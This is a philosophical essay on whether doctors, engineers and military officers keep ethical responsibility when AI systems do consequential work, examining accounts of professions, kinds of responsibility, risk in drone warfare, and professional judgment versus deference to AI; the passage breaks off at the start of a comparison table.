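# Can Professions Keep Ethical Responsibility When AI Does the Consequential Work?

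## What a profession is and what its members answer for

A profession is an occupation whose members have specialised knowledge, control who may practise, and answer to the public for how they use what they know. Medicine and law are the standard examples, and many writers add engineering and the military officer corps. These occupations are distinctive partly because other people's lives depend on a doctor's diagnosis, an officer's order to strike, or an engineer's calculation of the load a beam will carry. Consequential work is the part of a job that determines the outcome for someone else. Until recently, only people could do most of it. AI systems now do some of it, and philosophers, regulators and the professions disagree about whether practitioners can remain responsible for decisions they did not make.

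### Three accounts of a profession

Scholars define professions in ways that pull apart, so an occupation that hands work to machines might fail one definition and still meet another.

In *The Soldier and the State* (1957), the political scientist Samuel Huntington argued that military officers are professionals, like doctors, lawyers and clergy, because they have expertise, responsibility and corporateness. Swain and Pierce explain these terms for a newer generation of American officers in *The Profession of Arms* (2017). An officer's expertise is the management of violence, which includes organising and training a force, planning what it will do, and directing it in and out of combat. Responsibility is the duty to use that expertise in society's service. By corporateness Huntington meant officers' sense of themselves as a group apart, which in practice includes a large say over who joins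 and who must leave. A writer for the Australian Army Research Centre calls Huntington's views foundational but outdated, notably on what counts as military expertise and where the profession's boundaries lie.

Eliot Freidson, a sociologist who studied American doctors in the 1960s, explained professions primarily in terms of power. *The Professional Dominance Perspective, Revisited* summarises his view that a profession is an occupation that has won the right to direct its own work and keeps that right by persuading everyone else that its members are exceptionally trustworthy. In *Medical Personnel*, Freidson traced doctors' power largely to the state, which grants them a monopoly through licensing. Their terms of work varied considerably by country. British doctors negotiated with a national health service, while Soviet doctors had no independent body to negotiate for them. Yet as far as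 he could tell, the profession itself decided everywhere what counted as acceptable medicine. The sociologist Everett Hughes had earlier called this sort of permission a "licence". He used "mandate" for something broader, which Schneewind, in *Social Authority*, explains as the authority to tell other people how to think and act in the occupation's whole field.

In *Profession and Professionalism*, the philosopher Michael Davis argues that a shared commitment makes an occupation a profession, not a licence or a monopoly. Its members voluntarily organise to earn their living by openly serving a moral ideal, and they hold themselves to standards above those set by law, the market and ordinary morality. Physicians organise to cure the sick, and engineers to produce safe and useful objects. Davis does not count technical managers as a profession, because they have the income and schooling but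 no common ideal, but he does count nurses, who earn much less. Someone who says "I am an engineer" gets work partly because employers expect engineers to keep to engineers' standards. Davis argues that the standards are therefore binding, since a person who takes the job on those terms and then does less is exploiting a cooperative practice he joined freely, which is cheating and so morally wrong. In *Engineering and ethics* (Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1998), Davis traces engineering to a French army corps formed in 1676. He writes that it became a profession only as membership came to depend on a certain kind of knowledge and a commitment to use it as a code of ethics directs.

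### The bargain and its rules

Writers in all three traditions describe some kind of exchange. Most people cannot check a surgeon's or a structural engineer's work, so society grants the profession wide discretion, often a monopoly, and lets it police its own members. In return, society expects those members to be competent and to account for their work when things go wrong. Swain and Pierce note that Americans have given their armed forces custody of nuclear weapons, a separate legal code and a high degree of discretion in using lethal force. Classics of Strategy's guide to Huntington's *The Soldier and the State* describes his theory of civilian control as a bargain in which politicians leave officers alone in military affairs and officers carry out the wishes of whoever legitimately governs.

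Freidson doubted that doctors kept their side of the bargain. In a large group practice that he studied with Buford Rhea, physicians tended to keep complaints about colleagues to themselves, and the practice had no sanction between a talking-to and expulsion. More generally, American doctors dealt with a bad colleague by refusing to work with him or send him patients. He then practised out of their sight, among people with standards like his own. Freidson admitted that his evidence was slender, and it is now sixty years old, but it is a reason not to compare AI with an idealised profession that polices itself well.

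Professions write their promises down. The U.S. Army's command regulation, *AR 600–20* (2025), makes commanders "responsible for everything their command does or fails to do". They may delegate portions of their authority to subordinates and hold those subordinates responsible as well, but they keep overall responsibility.

The General Medical Council (GMC), which registers doctors in the United Kingdom, relies more on doctors' reasons than on their rank. Under its *Good medical practice*, doctors must use their own judgment to decide which standards apply to each case. Those who do so in good faith and in the patient's interest should be able to explain and justify what they did. Not every lapse counts as serious. When someone raises a concern, the GMC considers how far the doctor departed from the standards, any problems in the surrounding system, and whether the doctor has understood and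 corrected the mistake. It does all this because, as its list of duties says, patients must be able to trust doctors with their lives.

The equivalent document for American engineers is the National Society of Professional Engineers' *Code of Ethics for Engineers*. It requires engineers to put public safety first and accept personal responsibility for their work, though they may seek indemnity for anything short of gross negligence. If someone overrules their judgment and lives are at risk, they must notify their employer or client and any other appropriate authority. They may not sign a plan prepared outside their direction and control, a rule now relevant to designs drafted by AI.

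An engineer can hold the title, sign off on the work and still break this promise. The textbook chapter *Ethics & Professional Responsibility* describes the night before the space shuttle Challenger's last launch, in January 1986. Robert Lund, vice-president for engineering at the contractor Morton Thiokol, had opposed the launch because near-freezing weather might stop the O-rings from sealing the joints of the booster rockets. NASA's launch centre pressed for approval, and Lund's boss told him to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund changed his mind, and seven astronauts died. In the textbook's reading, he let the company's needs take over his judgment and ranked them above the astronauts' safety. The launch therefore got its required engineering approval without the engineer's judgment that the approval was supposed to represent.

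### Kinds of responsibility

The last few paragraphs have used "responsible" in several senses. The encyclopedia article *Responsibility* recounts how the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished four in 1968, using a story about a drunken sea captain who lost his ship and blamed the winter storms. The four are causal, role, liability and capacity responsibility. Capacity responsibility is the ability to understand and control one's own conduct, which practising professionals can normally take for granted. For professional work, it is more useful to keep the other three senses and divide moral responsibility into blameworthiness and answerability.

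Suppose a hospital doctor means to prescribe 1 milligram of a drug but types 10. A nurse gives the dose and the patient nearly dies.

**Causal responsibility** means having caused the harm. The doctor's typing and the nurse's injection both caused it. A storm or a faulty pump can also be causally responsible, so no moral conclusion follows from causal responsibility alone.

**Role responsibility** consists of the duties that come with a position. The doctor had a duty to get the dose right before anything went wrong, and the nurse and the pharmacist had duties of their own. According to the textbook chapter, professional responsibility is mostly a matter of seeing what the job requires and taking it on, and the question of whom to blame comes up once that has failed.

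**Blameworthiness** is deserving blame for the harm, and philosophers usually attach two conditions to it. Under the control condition, the person must have had enough control over what happened to prevent it. Under the knowledge condition, she must have known what she was doing and what it might lead to, or have been in a position to foresee it. The doctor who carelessly typed 10 meets both, since nobody forced her and she could have foreseen what a tenfold dose might do. If a hidden software fault changed her 1 to a 10 after she had checked it, she meets neither. Negligence is the harder case. Greenberg, in *What Does It Say About Me*, describes a doctor who prescribes a drug to which her patient is allergic because she never found out about the allergy. She did not know, but she should have, and most people would blame her. Earlier choices can also matter. Hart's captain may have had little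 control on the night of the wreck, but he had chosen to drink.

**Answerability** means that others can rightly ask you to explain and justify what happened. A person can be answerable without being to blame. If a software fault changed a patient's dose, the family may still ask the doctor what she ordered, what she checked and why she trusted the system, and she owes them a reply even if it clears her. Doctors have tended to tie answerability closely to judgment. Freidson describes the sociologist Mary Goss's research in a hospital where senior physicians reviewed their juniors' cases and gave advice but very rarely orders. A junior could reject the advice if he could justify his handling of the case and took personal responsibility for the outcome.

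**Liability** is the legal burden of paying, losing a licence or suffering punishment, with or without blame. A court may make the hospital pay for the doctor's slip although its directors did nothing wrong. Criminal liability usually requires more, and Greenberg notes that negligence often has to be gross to count as a crime. Military law has a similar threshold. A legal document from Captain Ernest Medina's court-martial over the 1968 My Lai massacre, reproduced by Digital History, contains the familiar rule that a commander is responsible for everything his unit does. But it limits criminal responsibility to a commander who knowingly took part in his men's crimes or knowingly failed to stop them when he could.

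People often confuse these kinds of responsibility. According to the textbook chapter, for instance, professionals can be responsible for failing to weigh the right factors even when they could not have foreseen the harm. That is plausible as a claim about lawsuits and licences, but it conflicts with the knowledge condition if it is a claim about blame.

### The argument about AI

The worry that AI will empty out professional responsibility can take the form of an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

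1. Professional responsibility requires that practitioners exercise judgment over the consequential work.
2. It also requires that they bear risk for that work.
3. AI removes the judgment, the risk, or both.
4. So professions that hand such work to AI lose their ethical responsibility for it.

Professional judgment here means deciding what a particular case calls for when rules and data do not settle it. Bearing risk means that practitioners could themselves lose something if the work goes wrong, whether life, money, licence, reputation or peace of mind. If responsibility requires both judgment and risk, AI has to remove only one of them to end it. A critic of this argument therefore has to show more than a defender does. For both judgment and risk, the critic must show either that responsibility can survive without it or that practitioners who use AI still have it.

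The premise about judgment has wide support. The textbook chapter defines a profession partly as work that calls for judgment "not entirely routine or susceptible to mechanization". The sociologist Talcott Parsons, and A. M. Carr-Saunders and P. A. Wilson before him, used the same idea to explain why doctors escape close regulation. Freidson was not convinced. He pointed out that medicine rests on more exact science than the other old professions do, and that much everyday practice is trivial routine. Doctors who fear blame also have a motive to exaggerate how uncertain their work is. If he was right, handing routine prescribing to a machine takes less judgment away from doctors than they are likely to say.

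Command is a difficulty for the same premise, because commanders are responsible for acts that depended on their subordinates' judgment. Kuennen (2023), *Developing Leaders of Character for Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, describes a workshop in Texas where cadets, students, philosophers and airmen discussed a hypothetical case in which an AI targeting tool had contributed to avoidable civilian deaths. They argued for half an hour over whether the analyst who used the tool, the developers, the leaders who adopted it or the operator who acted on its output was responsible. Then a young officer answered, as if it were obvious, "The commander." That may be right about role responsibility, but it is less clear that it carries over to blame. The comparison with ordinary command is also imperfect, because a targeting tool cannot answer for what it did as a subordinate can.

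Soldiers provide the most natural support for the premise about risk. Swain and Pierce hold that Americans respect their armed forces because service members are willing to risk life and limb, not because they are willing to kill. Similarly, in a University of Kansas study that Freidson cites, medical students preferred specialties in which a mistake could kill or disable someone, and looked down on dermatology because so little could go wrong. But the patient bore that danger. The doctor mostly risked a good name, and it is not obvious that this is the same kind of risk as a soldier's risk of death. Davis's definition of a profession does not mention risk.

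The conclusion is ambiguous because "ethical responsibility" could mean role responsibility, blameworthiness or answerability. Liability is easy to preserve because a legislature can make a hospital pay for any harm its dosing software causes. Blameworthiness is much harder to preserve if the doctor could neither control nor foresee the software's error. A profession might well keep liability but lose blameworthiness, and people would disagree about whether it had kept its promise.

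How much consequential work AI had taken over by late 2026 varied by profession. Armed forces were using it to help select targets, while official American policy still called for human judgment over the use of force. In engineering, AI could draft calculations and design documents, but a licensed engineer still had to decide whether to seal them. Doctors were arguing about whether AI should replace them. In August, *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (Owens, 2026) reported on an opinion piece in the medical journal *JAMA*, in which the former White House adviser Ezekiel Emanuel and his co-authors argued that generative AI already matches or beats doctors at taking histories, diagnosing, choosing tests, prescribing and managing chronic disease, and that keeping a human in the loop may make care worse. The American Medical Association insisted the same week that physicians must stay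 in the loop, and its chief executive, John Whyte, denied that performing a diagnostic test amounts to practising medicine. Utah had meanwhile opened the way to AI prescription refills, and Owens wrote that the question of who would be liable for an AI system's errors remained largely unaddressed.

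## Does responsibility depend on bearing risk?

The claim that practitioners must bear risk for their work can refer to several kinds of risk. Bodily risk is the chance of death, injury or infection. Legal and financial risk is the chance of paying damages, losing a licence or going to prison. Reputational risk is the chance that colleagues and clients stop trusting the practitioner. Moral risk is the chance that the practitioner will be troubled by what they did. At worst, this distress becomes moral injury, a lasting distress at having done, failed to prevent or witnessed something that violates one's own moral beliefs.

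An airline pilot risks his licence, his reputation, his peace of mind and his life. A surgeon risks the first three, but she survives an operation that kills the patient. A drone operator thousands of miles from the target is safe from the enemy, though he can still face a court-martial, and some operators report moral injury.

The source of the danger also matters. People have a reason to be careful when their own mistakes put them in danger, as with a pilot, who is more likely to die if she flies badly. But an infantryman's danger comes mostly from the enemy, and a doctor's danger in an epidemic comes from the disease, so either may die after doing everything right. Facing that kind of danger mostly shows that a person was willing to turn up.

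### Where the professions' norms come from

The norm that soldiers accept the risk of death got its best-known name from *The Profession of Arms*, lectures the British general Sir John Hackett gave in 1962. He described the basis of military life as "the ordered application of force under an unlimited liability". In business, a partner with unlimited liability can lose everything he owns, and a soldier can lose his life. Hackett thought of this liability as a clause in an unwritten contract, and thought it set soldiers somewhat apart from other citizens. He warned that treating a military operation as just another engineering project could end badly once soldiers were called on to risk their lives.

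Hackett's "unlimited liability" is a soldier's obligation to go into danger if ordered, not legal liability or a measure of how much danger the soldier is in on a given day. Hackett knew that a modern force needs many people who support the fighting without doing any. A clerk in uniform has the same unlimited liability as a rifleman because a commander can order either of them forward. By that standard, a drone operator has it too, as long as the air force could post him to a combat zone.

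The norm that doctors should treat patients despite the risk to themselves developed fairly late. Many physicians fled the Black Death. In an American Medical Association (AMA) article, the medical ethicist Matthew Wynia says that those who stayed did so out of Christian charity and in the hope of fame and of getting into heaven. He dates the idea of a professional duty to the 1800s. In its first code, in 1847, the AMA told physicians to face pestilence "even at the jeopardy of their own lives". According to Huber and Wynia's *When Pestilence Prevails* (2004), the duty to treat became accepted once people saw that doctors could catch diseases from their patients, an organised profession existed to promote the duty, and the public had come to rely on it.

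Danger was long an ordinary part of a doctor's work. In *Ethics during epidemics*, Wynia says that in the early twentieth century more than a fifth of each year's medical class developed active tuberculosis, and some of them died. Antibiotics made medicine much safer, and doctors partly forgot that it had been dangerous. When AIDS appeared, they argued over whether they had to risk catching a lethal, poorly understood disease. The question returned with SARS in 2003 and again with COVID-19. In 2021 the AMA's governing body asked its ethics council to reconsider how much danger the profession could require an individual doctor to accept.

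In AMA's *Pandemic Ethics and the Duty of Care* (2022), the council answered that the duty to treat is fundamental but not absolute. Doctors may weigh how urgently a patient needs care, how likely the care is to work, how great the danger is, and who else depends on them. They must also consider the patients who will need them later. The AMA's disaster guidance (2010) had already made this point, describing the physician workforce as "not an unlimited resource". In return, hospitals owe their staff protective equipment and sensible staffing. The council conceded that doctors might resent taking risks that better preparation would have avoided, but held that the duty to treat ultimately outweighs such institutional failures.

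Builders have a different, much older norm about their own bad work. Hammurabi's laws, which the Ancient History Sourcebook dates to about 1780 BC, imposed death on a builder whose badly made house collapsed and killed its owner. If the collapse ruined goods, he had to replace them and rebuild the house at his own expense. A surgeon whose operation killed a free patient lost his hands. Engineers now risk money and licences instead, as they did after the Hyatt Regency walkways fell in Kansas City in 1981.

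A person can bear a mortal risk for work without being responsible for it. Under Hammurabi's code, if a house collapsed and killed the owner's son, the builder's son was put to death. He bore this risk even if he had never worked on the house, and nobody would now call him responsible for the builder's work.

### Risk as an incentive

One argument for connecting responsibility with risk is that responsible work requires care, and people are more careful when carelessness will hurt them. The pilot is the ideal case, since a crash that kills her passengers will probably kill her too. The surgeon has a weaker incentive, but fear of a lawsuit or a ruined reputation also encourages care. If this argument is sound, practitioners should have something to lose when they get it wrong, though it need not be their lives.

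Invented figures show how the incentive works and where it gives out. Suppose that a doctor can check the doses an AI system recommends. Each check costs her $20 of effort and catches half of the system's errors, and each error she misses costs her $10,000 in damages and lost work. The check is worth, on average:

error rate × share of errors caught × cost of a missed error

If the system is wrong in 2% of cases, checking saves her an expected 0.02 × 0.5 × $10,000, or $100. The check costs $20, so she should do it. Now suppose the developer reduces the error rate to 0.1%. The expected saving falls to 0.001 × 0.5 × $10,000, or $5, but the check still costs $20. If she cares only about her own losses, she will stop checking. The penalty for a missed error would have to exceed $40,000 to make her start again.

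If a wrong dose does $1 million worth of harm, a check at the lower error rate is worth $500 to patients and costs the doctor $20, yet she has no selfish reason to do it. If investigators trace only one missed error in ten back to her, the penalty must exceed $400,000 to give her one. As a machine gets more reliable, it takes a larger penalty to keep a self-interested person checking it. Very large penalties may lead doctors to avoid a useful tool or turn away difficult patients, and doctors have been asking for a shield from liability for AI errors.

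The calculation leaves out conscience, which the AMA's 1847 *Code of Medical Ethics* treated as the most important thing. The code said that a physician's obligations were "the more deep and enduring" because no tribunal except his own conscience could punish carelessness. Perhaps this underestimated the courts, but the reasoning makes sense. If nobody else can catch a doctor's mistakes, patients depend more on the doctor, who therefore owes them more care. On this view, a doctor who faces no penalty is still fully responsible.

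In war, bodily risk can even be a bad incentive. A soldier under fire has a strong reason to protect himself, which may mean shooting before he has identified his target. His danger comes from the enemy and does not rise when he kills a civilian by mistake. Olsthoorn's *Killing from a Safe Distance* (2022) suggests that drone pilots may be less prone than troops on the battlefield to act from frustration, peer pressure or a wish for revenge.

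The incentive argument is stronger when applied to the people who start wars. McMahan (2012), in *Foreword to Killing by Remote Control*, observes that remote weapons appeal to democratic leaders because voters don't want to die, or have their children die, for aims that may not be worth it. Remote weapons remove that restraint on leaders. But the restraint came from the physical risk to other people and the risk to the leaders' own careers.

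### Risk as fairness

A different argument is that anyone who endangers other people should share the danger. Luban (2011), in *Risk Taking and Force Protection*, makes this precise with the risk transfer ratio, which is the extra risk to civilians divided by the risk that soldiers spare themselves. Suppose soldiers can either clear a neighbourhood house by house or shell it from a distance, and shelling cuts each soldier's chance of death from 3% to 1% but raises each civilian's from 2% to 12%. The civilians take on ten percentage points of risk so that the soldiers can avoid two, a ratio of five to one. Luban thinks such a trade is wrong because the soldiers treat their own lives as worth more than other people's. He does not expect commanders to have numbers like these, but they can often tell when a trade is very lopsided.

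This argument applies only when one person's safety puts someone else at greater risk. It doesn't apply to the surgeon, because she could not make the operation safer for her patient by endangering herself, and the patient has agreed to it for his own benefit. It doesn't apply to the pilot either. She is on board because someone has to fly the plane, and her death would not compensate the passengers. An epidemic is more like Luban's case because, as the AMA's ethics council pointed out, when one doctor refuses a risk, someone else has to bear it, usually a colleague.

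Even where the argument succeeds, it does not show that responsibility depends on risk. Soldiers are to blame if they shell the neighbourhood to keep themselves safe. If their safety removed their responsibility, there would be nobody to accuse of unfairness. In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2015) treat risk and responsibility as separate questions when they defend the use of some autonomous weapons. They argue that the crucial moral question is whether these weapons redistribute risk fairly, not who is responsible.

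### Risk as a source of knowledge

Perhaps only people who have been in danger understand what they are deciding. Paul Fussell, an American infantryman who became a literary critic, argued this fiercely about war. Luban recounts Fussell's attack on the philosopher J. Glenn Gray, who had served in the Second World War as an interrogator at division level, miles behind the front line. Fussell thought this distance disqualified Gray from moralising about men driven half mad by terror.

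Luban, who never served, agrees that civilians should defer to soldiers about what it is reasonable to expect in a firefight. But he points out that civilians caught in the battle could claim the same privilege and say that only people who have cowered in a cellar may decide how much danger to put them in. He also thinks that people could not make moral judgments at all if they could not imagine each other's situations.

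Surgeons are a simpler counterexample. A surgeon learns what a botched operation does to people by seeing the results on the ward, without having to undergo one herself. Drone crews sometimes see more of the results of their actions than people in greater danger do. Olsthoorn quotes Peter Lee, a former Royal Air Force chaplain who studied British Reaper drone crews, as saying that the crew of a Tornado jet flying low over the enemy may be more emotionally disengaged than a Reaper crew. The jet's crew could die, but they pass over in seconds, while the drone's crew can watch through its cameras. A practitioner who never sees the results of her decisions may well judge them badly, but putting her in danger would not correct that.

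### Risk as proof of commitment

The remaining argument is that accepting danger proves you are serious. Anyone can claim to care about civilians or patients, but caring is much harder to fake when it might get you killed. Americans' respect for soldiers who risk death and injury, which Swain and Pierce describe, seems to rest partly on this. Passengers may also like knowing that the pilot's own life depends on the landing.

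But being committed is different from proving it. Surgeons offer other proof, such as long training and a record that colleagues can inspect, and patients accept it. People can also prove their commitment to something terrible by accepting danger. Olsthoorn begins with the Japanese pilots of the Second World War who steered manned torpedoes called Kaitens, with no chance of survival, for a small gain in accuracy. They proved their commitment beyond doubt, but that doesn't settle whether anyone should have been doing the work.

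### The dispute over riskless war

Philosophers have debated this question most fiercely about war, where some weapons let one side kill at almost no risk to itself. Paul Kahn's *The Paradox of Riskless Warfare* (2002) contends that fighting this way challenges the traditional moral justification for combat. If only one side is at risk, Kahn argues, war must become policing, with different rules for opening fire and different institutions to control the decision to use force.

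Kaempf, in *Postheroic U.S. Warfare and the Moral Justification for Killing in War*, sets out the reasoning behind this sort of view at length. In outline:

1. A soldier may kill an enemy soldier who has done no personal wrong.
2. What makes this permissible is that each threatens the other, so that each kills in self-defence.
3. A soldier whom the enemy cannot threaten is not killing in self-defence.
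4. So the usual permission to kill does not cover him.

Kaempf's main example is NATO's 1999 air war over Kosovo, in which the United States had no combat deaths. He also points out that when American forces overthrew the Taliban and Saddam Hussein, enemy action caused only 8 of their 40 deaths in Afghanistan up to March 2002 and 31 of their 139 deaths in Iraq up to President Bush's "Mission Accomplished" speech. Those counts cover only the early part of each war, and by August 2012 the two wars had killed more than 6,000 American service members. Kaempf acknowledges this toll but considers it low by historical standards.

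The second premise is the weak one. Kaempf grants that every army tries to put the enemy in more danger than itself, and that perfectly equal wars have hardly ever happened. He therefore requires only rough symmetry across the whole conflict, and it is unclear how rough it may be. 1000-Word Philosophy's *The Ethics of Drone Strikes* (2014) presents the common reply that drones are one more step in a long history of moving soldiers further from their enemies, and that most people accept the earlier steps. Defending others can also justify force, and we do not think a police marksman who shoots a hostage-taker from the safety of a rooftop needs to be in danger himself.

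Kahn could answer that the marksman illustrates his point, since police officers work under much tighter rules than soldiers do. That is a serious argument about when drone operators may kill, but it doesn't support the idea that people at no risk have no responsibility. If Kahn is right, an operator who kills someone he had no permission to kill has more to answer for than an ordinary soldier.

Bradley Strawser, a philosopher at the Naval Postgraduate School, reached nearly the opposite conclusion in a 2010 paper. His "principle of unnecessary risk", which Olsthoorn quotes, is that someone who orders another person to achieve a good goal must not expose that person to potentially lethal risk unless the risk helps achieve the goal in a way that safer means cannot. The order must also not violate justice or make the world worse. By this principle, commanders have a duty to send a drone if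 it can carry out a justified mission as well as a manned aircraft.

The duty to avoid unnecessary risk is difficult to reject. A commander who sent pilots over a missile battery for the sake of a fair fight would be doing something monstrous. Critics have mostly challenged how the principle is applied, and *Uninhabited aerial vehicles and the asymmetry objection*, by Galliott, examines the inequality between the two sides. As one way this inequality might matter, Olsthoorn reports a Pakistani Taliban commander's claim that every drone attack brought him three or four suicide bombers, though the commander had obvious reasons to exaggerate. Olsthoorn also notes that governments use drones where they would never have sent a manned aircraft, so the alternative to a drone strike is sometimes no strike. If drones do lead to more killing, Strawser's own condition about making the world worse would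 count against them. Much of this dispute is therefore about facts, and it does not undermine the duty itself.

Michael Walzer, the best-known modern theorist of just war, asks soldiers to accept some risk for the sake of civilians. Traditional doctrine permits soldiers to cause civilian deaths that they foresee but do not intend, if the number is proportionate to the military gain. Walzer thinks this standard is too easy to meet, and requires soldiers to actively try to spare civilians, "accepting costs" to themselves. His example, as Luban retells it, is Frank Richards, a British soldier in the First World War whose job was to throw grenades into French cellars where Germans might be hiding. Richards first shouted a warning for any civilians inside, though any Germans there could then have come out shooting. Walzer regarded this as what we expect of soldiers, not as heroism.

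The Israeli philosopher Asa Kasher and Major General Amos Yadlin argued that a soldier is a citizen in uniform, often a conscript, and that his state owes him more protection than it owes foreigners outside its control, including enemy civilians. Walzer and Avishai Margalit replied with imaginary cases in which Hezbollah fighters have seized an Israeli kibbutz. The hostages are first Israelis, then American supporters of Israel, then American protesters against it, and finally Lebanese villagers. Walzer and Margalit found no case in which soldiers were entitled to take less care with the hostages. Luban supports them, arguing that soldiers have a special duty to protect their own people from the enemy but owe everyone protection from the violence they themselves create.

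In Kosovo, NATO's aircraft flew high to avoid anti-aircraft fire, which reportedly made their bombing somewhat less accurate. Olsthoorn puts the civilian dead at about 500 and Luban at more than a thousand. On Walzer's view, the pilots should have flown lower if that would have saved civilians. McMahan points out that nobody knows the relevant probabilities even approximately, so it is hard to determine how much lower they should have flown.

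Drones weaken the connection between the soldier's risk and the civilian's safety. A drone can fly low and slowly, and its crew can take their time identifying the people on the screen. Olsthoorn asks what would be gained by sending a manned aircraft instead if it endangered both the pilot and the people below. It might show the pilot's good faith, but it would put civilians in danger to do so. His criticism seems right even on Walzer's own terms. Richards's shout was admirable because it could save the people in the cellar, and if he had had a safe way to find out who was down there, he should have used it.

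The political scientist Christian Enemark and the philosopher Robert Sparrow have argued that remote warfare leaves little room for courage, which soldiers have long treated as their central virtue. This is true of physical courage, more or less by definition. Joseph Chapa, an American air force officer and philosopher, has replied that remote crews still make a sacrifice, because killing has a moral cost even for people in no danger. An operator may also need moral courage, for instance to refuse to fire when a commander is impatient.

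Olsthoorn's more radical reply is that soldiers are defined by their restraint in using violence, and that justice and temperance matter more to the profession than bravery. It is doubtful that this describes what soldiers admire in each other, but it better describes what everyone else needs from them. Susan Sontag caused outrage a week after the attacks of 11 September 2001 by writing that the hijackers were not cowards. If she was right, physical courage is compatible with mass murder, and losing that courage would not in itself mean that a profession had lost its ethics.

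### Which risks are necessary

Professionals can be responsible without bearing bodily risk, as surgeons are. The four arguments show at most that professionals have a reason to accept danger when doing so protects someone else. Soldiers and doctors sometimes have that reason, and they are then responsible for whether they act on it.

Responsibility does not require legal or financial risk either. An engineer whose insurer would pay the full claim can still deserve blame for a bridge that collapses, and the bereaved can still demand an explanation from her. Penalties are useful in practice because some practitioners will not check carefully without them. As the dosing example shows, the need for penalties grows as errors become rarer, so a profession that relies on very accurate machines may need larger penalties or some other way to make sure that people check.

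Reputational and moral risk are harder to separate from responsibility. If others can rightly ask a doctor to justify what she did, she may have no good answer, and could then lose their trust and perhaps her self-respect. It is hard to see how she could be answerable without running this risk. But she runs it because she is answerable, so it cannot be what makes her answerable. She can also be responsible without suffering, since a surgeon who feels no distress after a careless operation is as much to blame as one who does.

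Professional responsibility therefore does not require risk in the sense of danger or punishment. If risk means only that a responsible person has a reputation and a conscience to lose, the claim that responsibility requires it is close to trivial. An argument that AI leaves professionals without real responsibility will have to rely on how AI affects their judgment.

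## What professional judgment is, and whether deferring to AI gives it up

A structural engineer finds the greatest bending moment in a simple beam under an even load by multiplying the load per metre by the square of the span and dividing by eight. This is calculation, because the inputs fix the answer, and if two engineers get different answers from the same inputs, at least one has made a mistake. Following a rule takes slightly more. A building code sets how much weight an office floor must carry, but the engineer has to recognise that the floor in front of her is an office floor. She needs judgment when the client mentions that the office may one day become an archive full of paper, because neither the formula nor the code determines whether he should pay for a stronger floor now.

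An officer needs judgment in this sense to weigh the civilians a strike may kill against the military value of the target. A doctor needs it to advise a frail man of 88 about an operation that might give him two good years or kill him.

Aristotle gave the classic account of good judgment in the *Nicomachean Ethics*. He called the ability to deliberate well about what to do *phronesis*, usually translated as practical wisdom. It concerns particular situations, so nobody can acquire it just by learning general truths. Aristotle observed that young people can be excellent mathematicians but do not seem to be practically wise, because practical wisdom requires experience, which takes time. He also distinguished it from cleverness, which is skill at reaching whatever goal one happens to have. Practical wisdom also requires aiming at the right things. By this standard, a system that picks the treatment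 most likely to prolong life is clever, but someone still has to decide whether prolonging life is the right aim for this patient.

The American scholar Donald Schön made a related point about modern professions in *The Reflective Practitioner* (1983), where he argued against the idea that professionals mainly apply science to problems other people hand them. Engineers may know how to build a road, but deciding which road to build involves geography, money and politics, and technique is most useful after that decision. Schön called this work problem setting. He thought good practitioners keep doing it during a job, as they notice that a case is not turning out as expected. A doctor might prescribe sleeping pills, hear that they haven't helped, and realise that she has been treating grief as insomnia.

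Neither account defines judgment as whatever machines cannot do. Some definitions of a profession come close to that, and they make the argument about AI too easy, because judgment then shrinks every time a machine improves. It is no longer natural to say that computers only follow rules, because current AI models learn from enormous numbers of examples and handle many cases that nobody wrote a rule for. It is more useful to ask which of a practitioner's decisions the AI is making, and whether she ought to be making them herself.

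### Bearing the moral weight

Some philosophers think that certain decisions should stay with people however good machines become. Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), argues for this roughly as follows:

1. Some decisions can change a person's whole life, and whoever makes them already has duties to that person, as a doctor has to her patient or a judge to a defendant.
2. The decision-maker owes the person recognition respect, which is the respect that people are due simply as human moral agents.
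3. Showing that respect requires bearing the moral weight of the decision, which means endorsing it for this person while grasping what it will do to his life.
4. An AI system cannot bear that weight, and someone who merely reports its output does not bear it either.
5. So leaving such a decision to AI wrongs the person, even if a good doctor or judge would have decided the same way.

Susienka's complaint is therefore separate from the worry that nobody will answer for an AI system's mistakes. She concludes that people have a moral right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases, and she wants the public to deliberate about which ones.

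She anticipates the objection that her argument unfairly assumes AI systems are not agents. She grants that they have goals and respond to their surroundings, but says they lack self-consciousness and do not share human vulnerability. She draws on a 2015 paper, co-written by the drone defender Bradley Strawser, for the claim that robots cannot in principle make moral judgments. She adds that even a machine capable of moral judgment would lack the obligations that people have to one another. The second reply is safer because it doesn't depend on what machines will eventually be like.

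The third premise is demanding for humans too. A tired doctor who discharges a patient without looking up from the screen has not borne any weight, so he is also at fault under Susienka's argument. Patients are owed a certain kind of attention, and a fair comparison with AI would have to account for how often they get it now.

If an AI system halved the risk of a fatal misdiagnosis, most patients would presumably give up a good deal of recognition for it. Susienka accepts that using AI may sometimes be the best option overall, and that someone who expects a biased judge might reasonably prefer a machine. She shows that something is lost, but it may still be worth losing. She goes too far in claiming that we can learn nothing about an individual case from probability. If nine in ten patients with the same scan died within a year, this patient has a good reason to put his affairs in order,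 and doctors have always reasoned from earlier patients to the next one.

The argument also leaves more room for deference than it seems to. Susienka objects to doctors who pass on an AI system's conclusion without endorsing it as their own. But a doctor can accept a diagnosis she did not make, work out what it means for this patient, tell him herself and stay to answer his questions. Doctors already do this with pathologists' reports on slides they have never seen. The argument would be harder to reconcile with a system that decided whether to treat the patient at all.

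The argument also doesn't carry over easily to the other two professions. Susienka sets autonomous weapons aside because her cases depend on existing relationships. A soldier usually has no relationship with the person he kills, and an engineer never meets most of the people who cross her bridge. Someone who thinks killing requires a human decision would need to start from a different premise.

### The case for deferring

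Suppose an AI system diagnoses more accurately than any doctor in a hospital, and the doctors cannot tell which of its answers are wrong. A doctor who follows her own opinion whenever she disagrees with the system will harm more patients than if she deferred to it. Since she owes her patients the best care she can provide, she should defer. If, as Michael Davis says, physicians organise to cure the sick, that ideal does not require them to do all the thinking themselves. We would not admire a family doctor who overruled a cardiologist out of pride in her own judgment, and it is hard to see why overruling a machine more reliable than the cardiologist would be any better.

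Ezekiel Emanuel and his co-authors took roughly this position in their August 2026 *JAMA* article, which predicted that autonomous AI would be ready for some, perhaps many, cognitive medical tasks by 2030. Much of their evidence appears in Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) and epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026). Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews one of the trials in more detail. The main comparisons are these:

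| Test | AI alone | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
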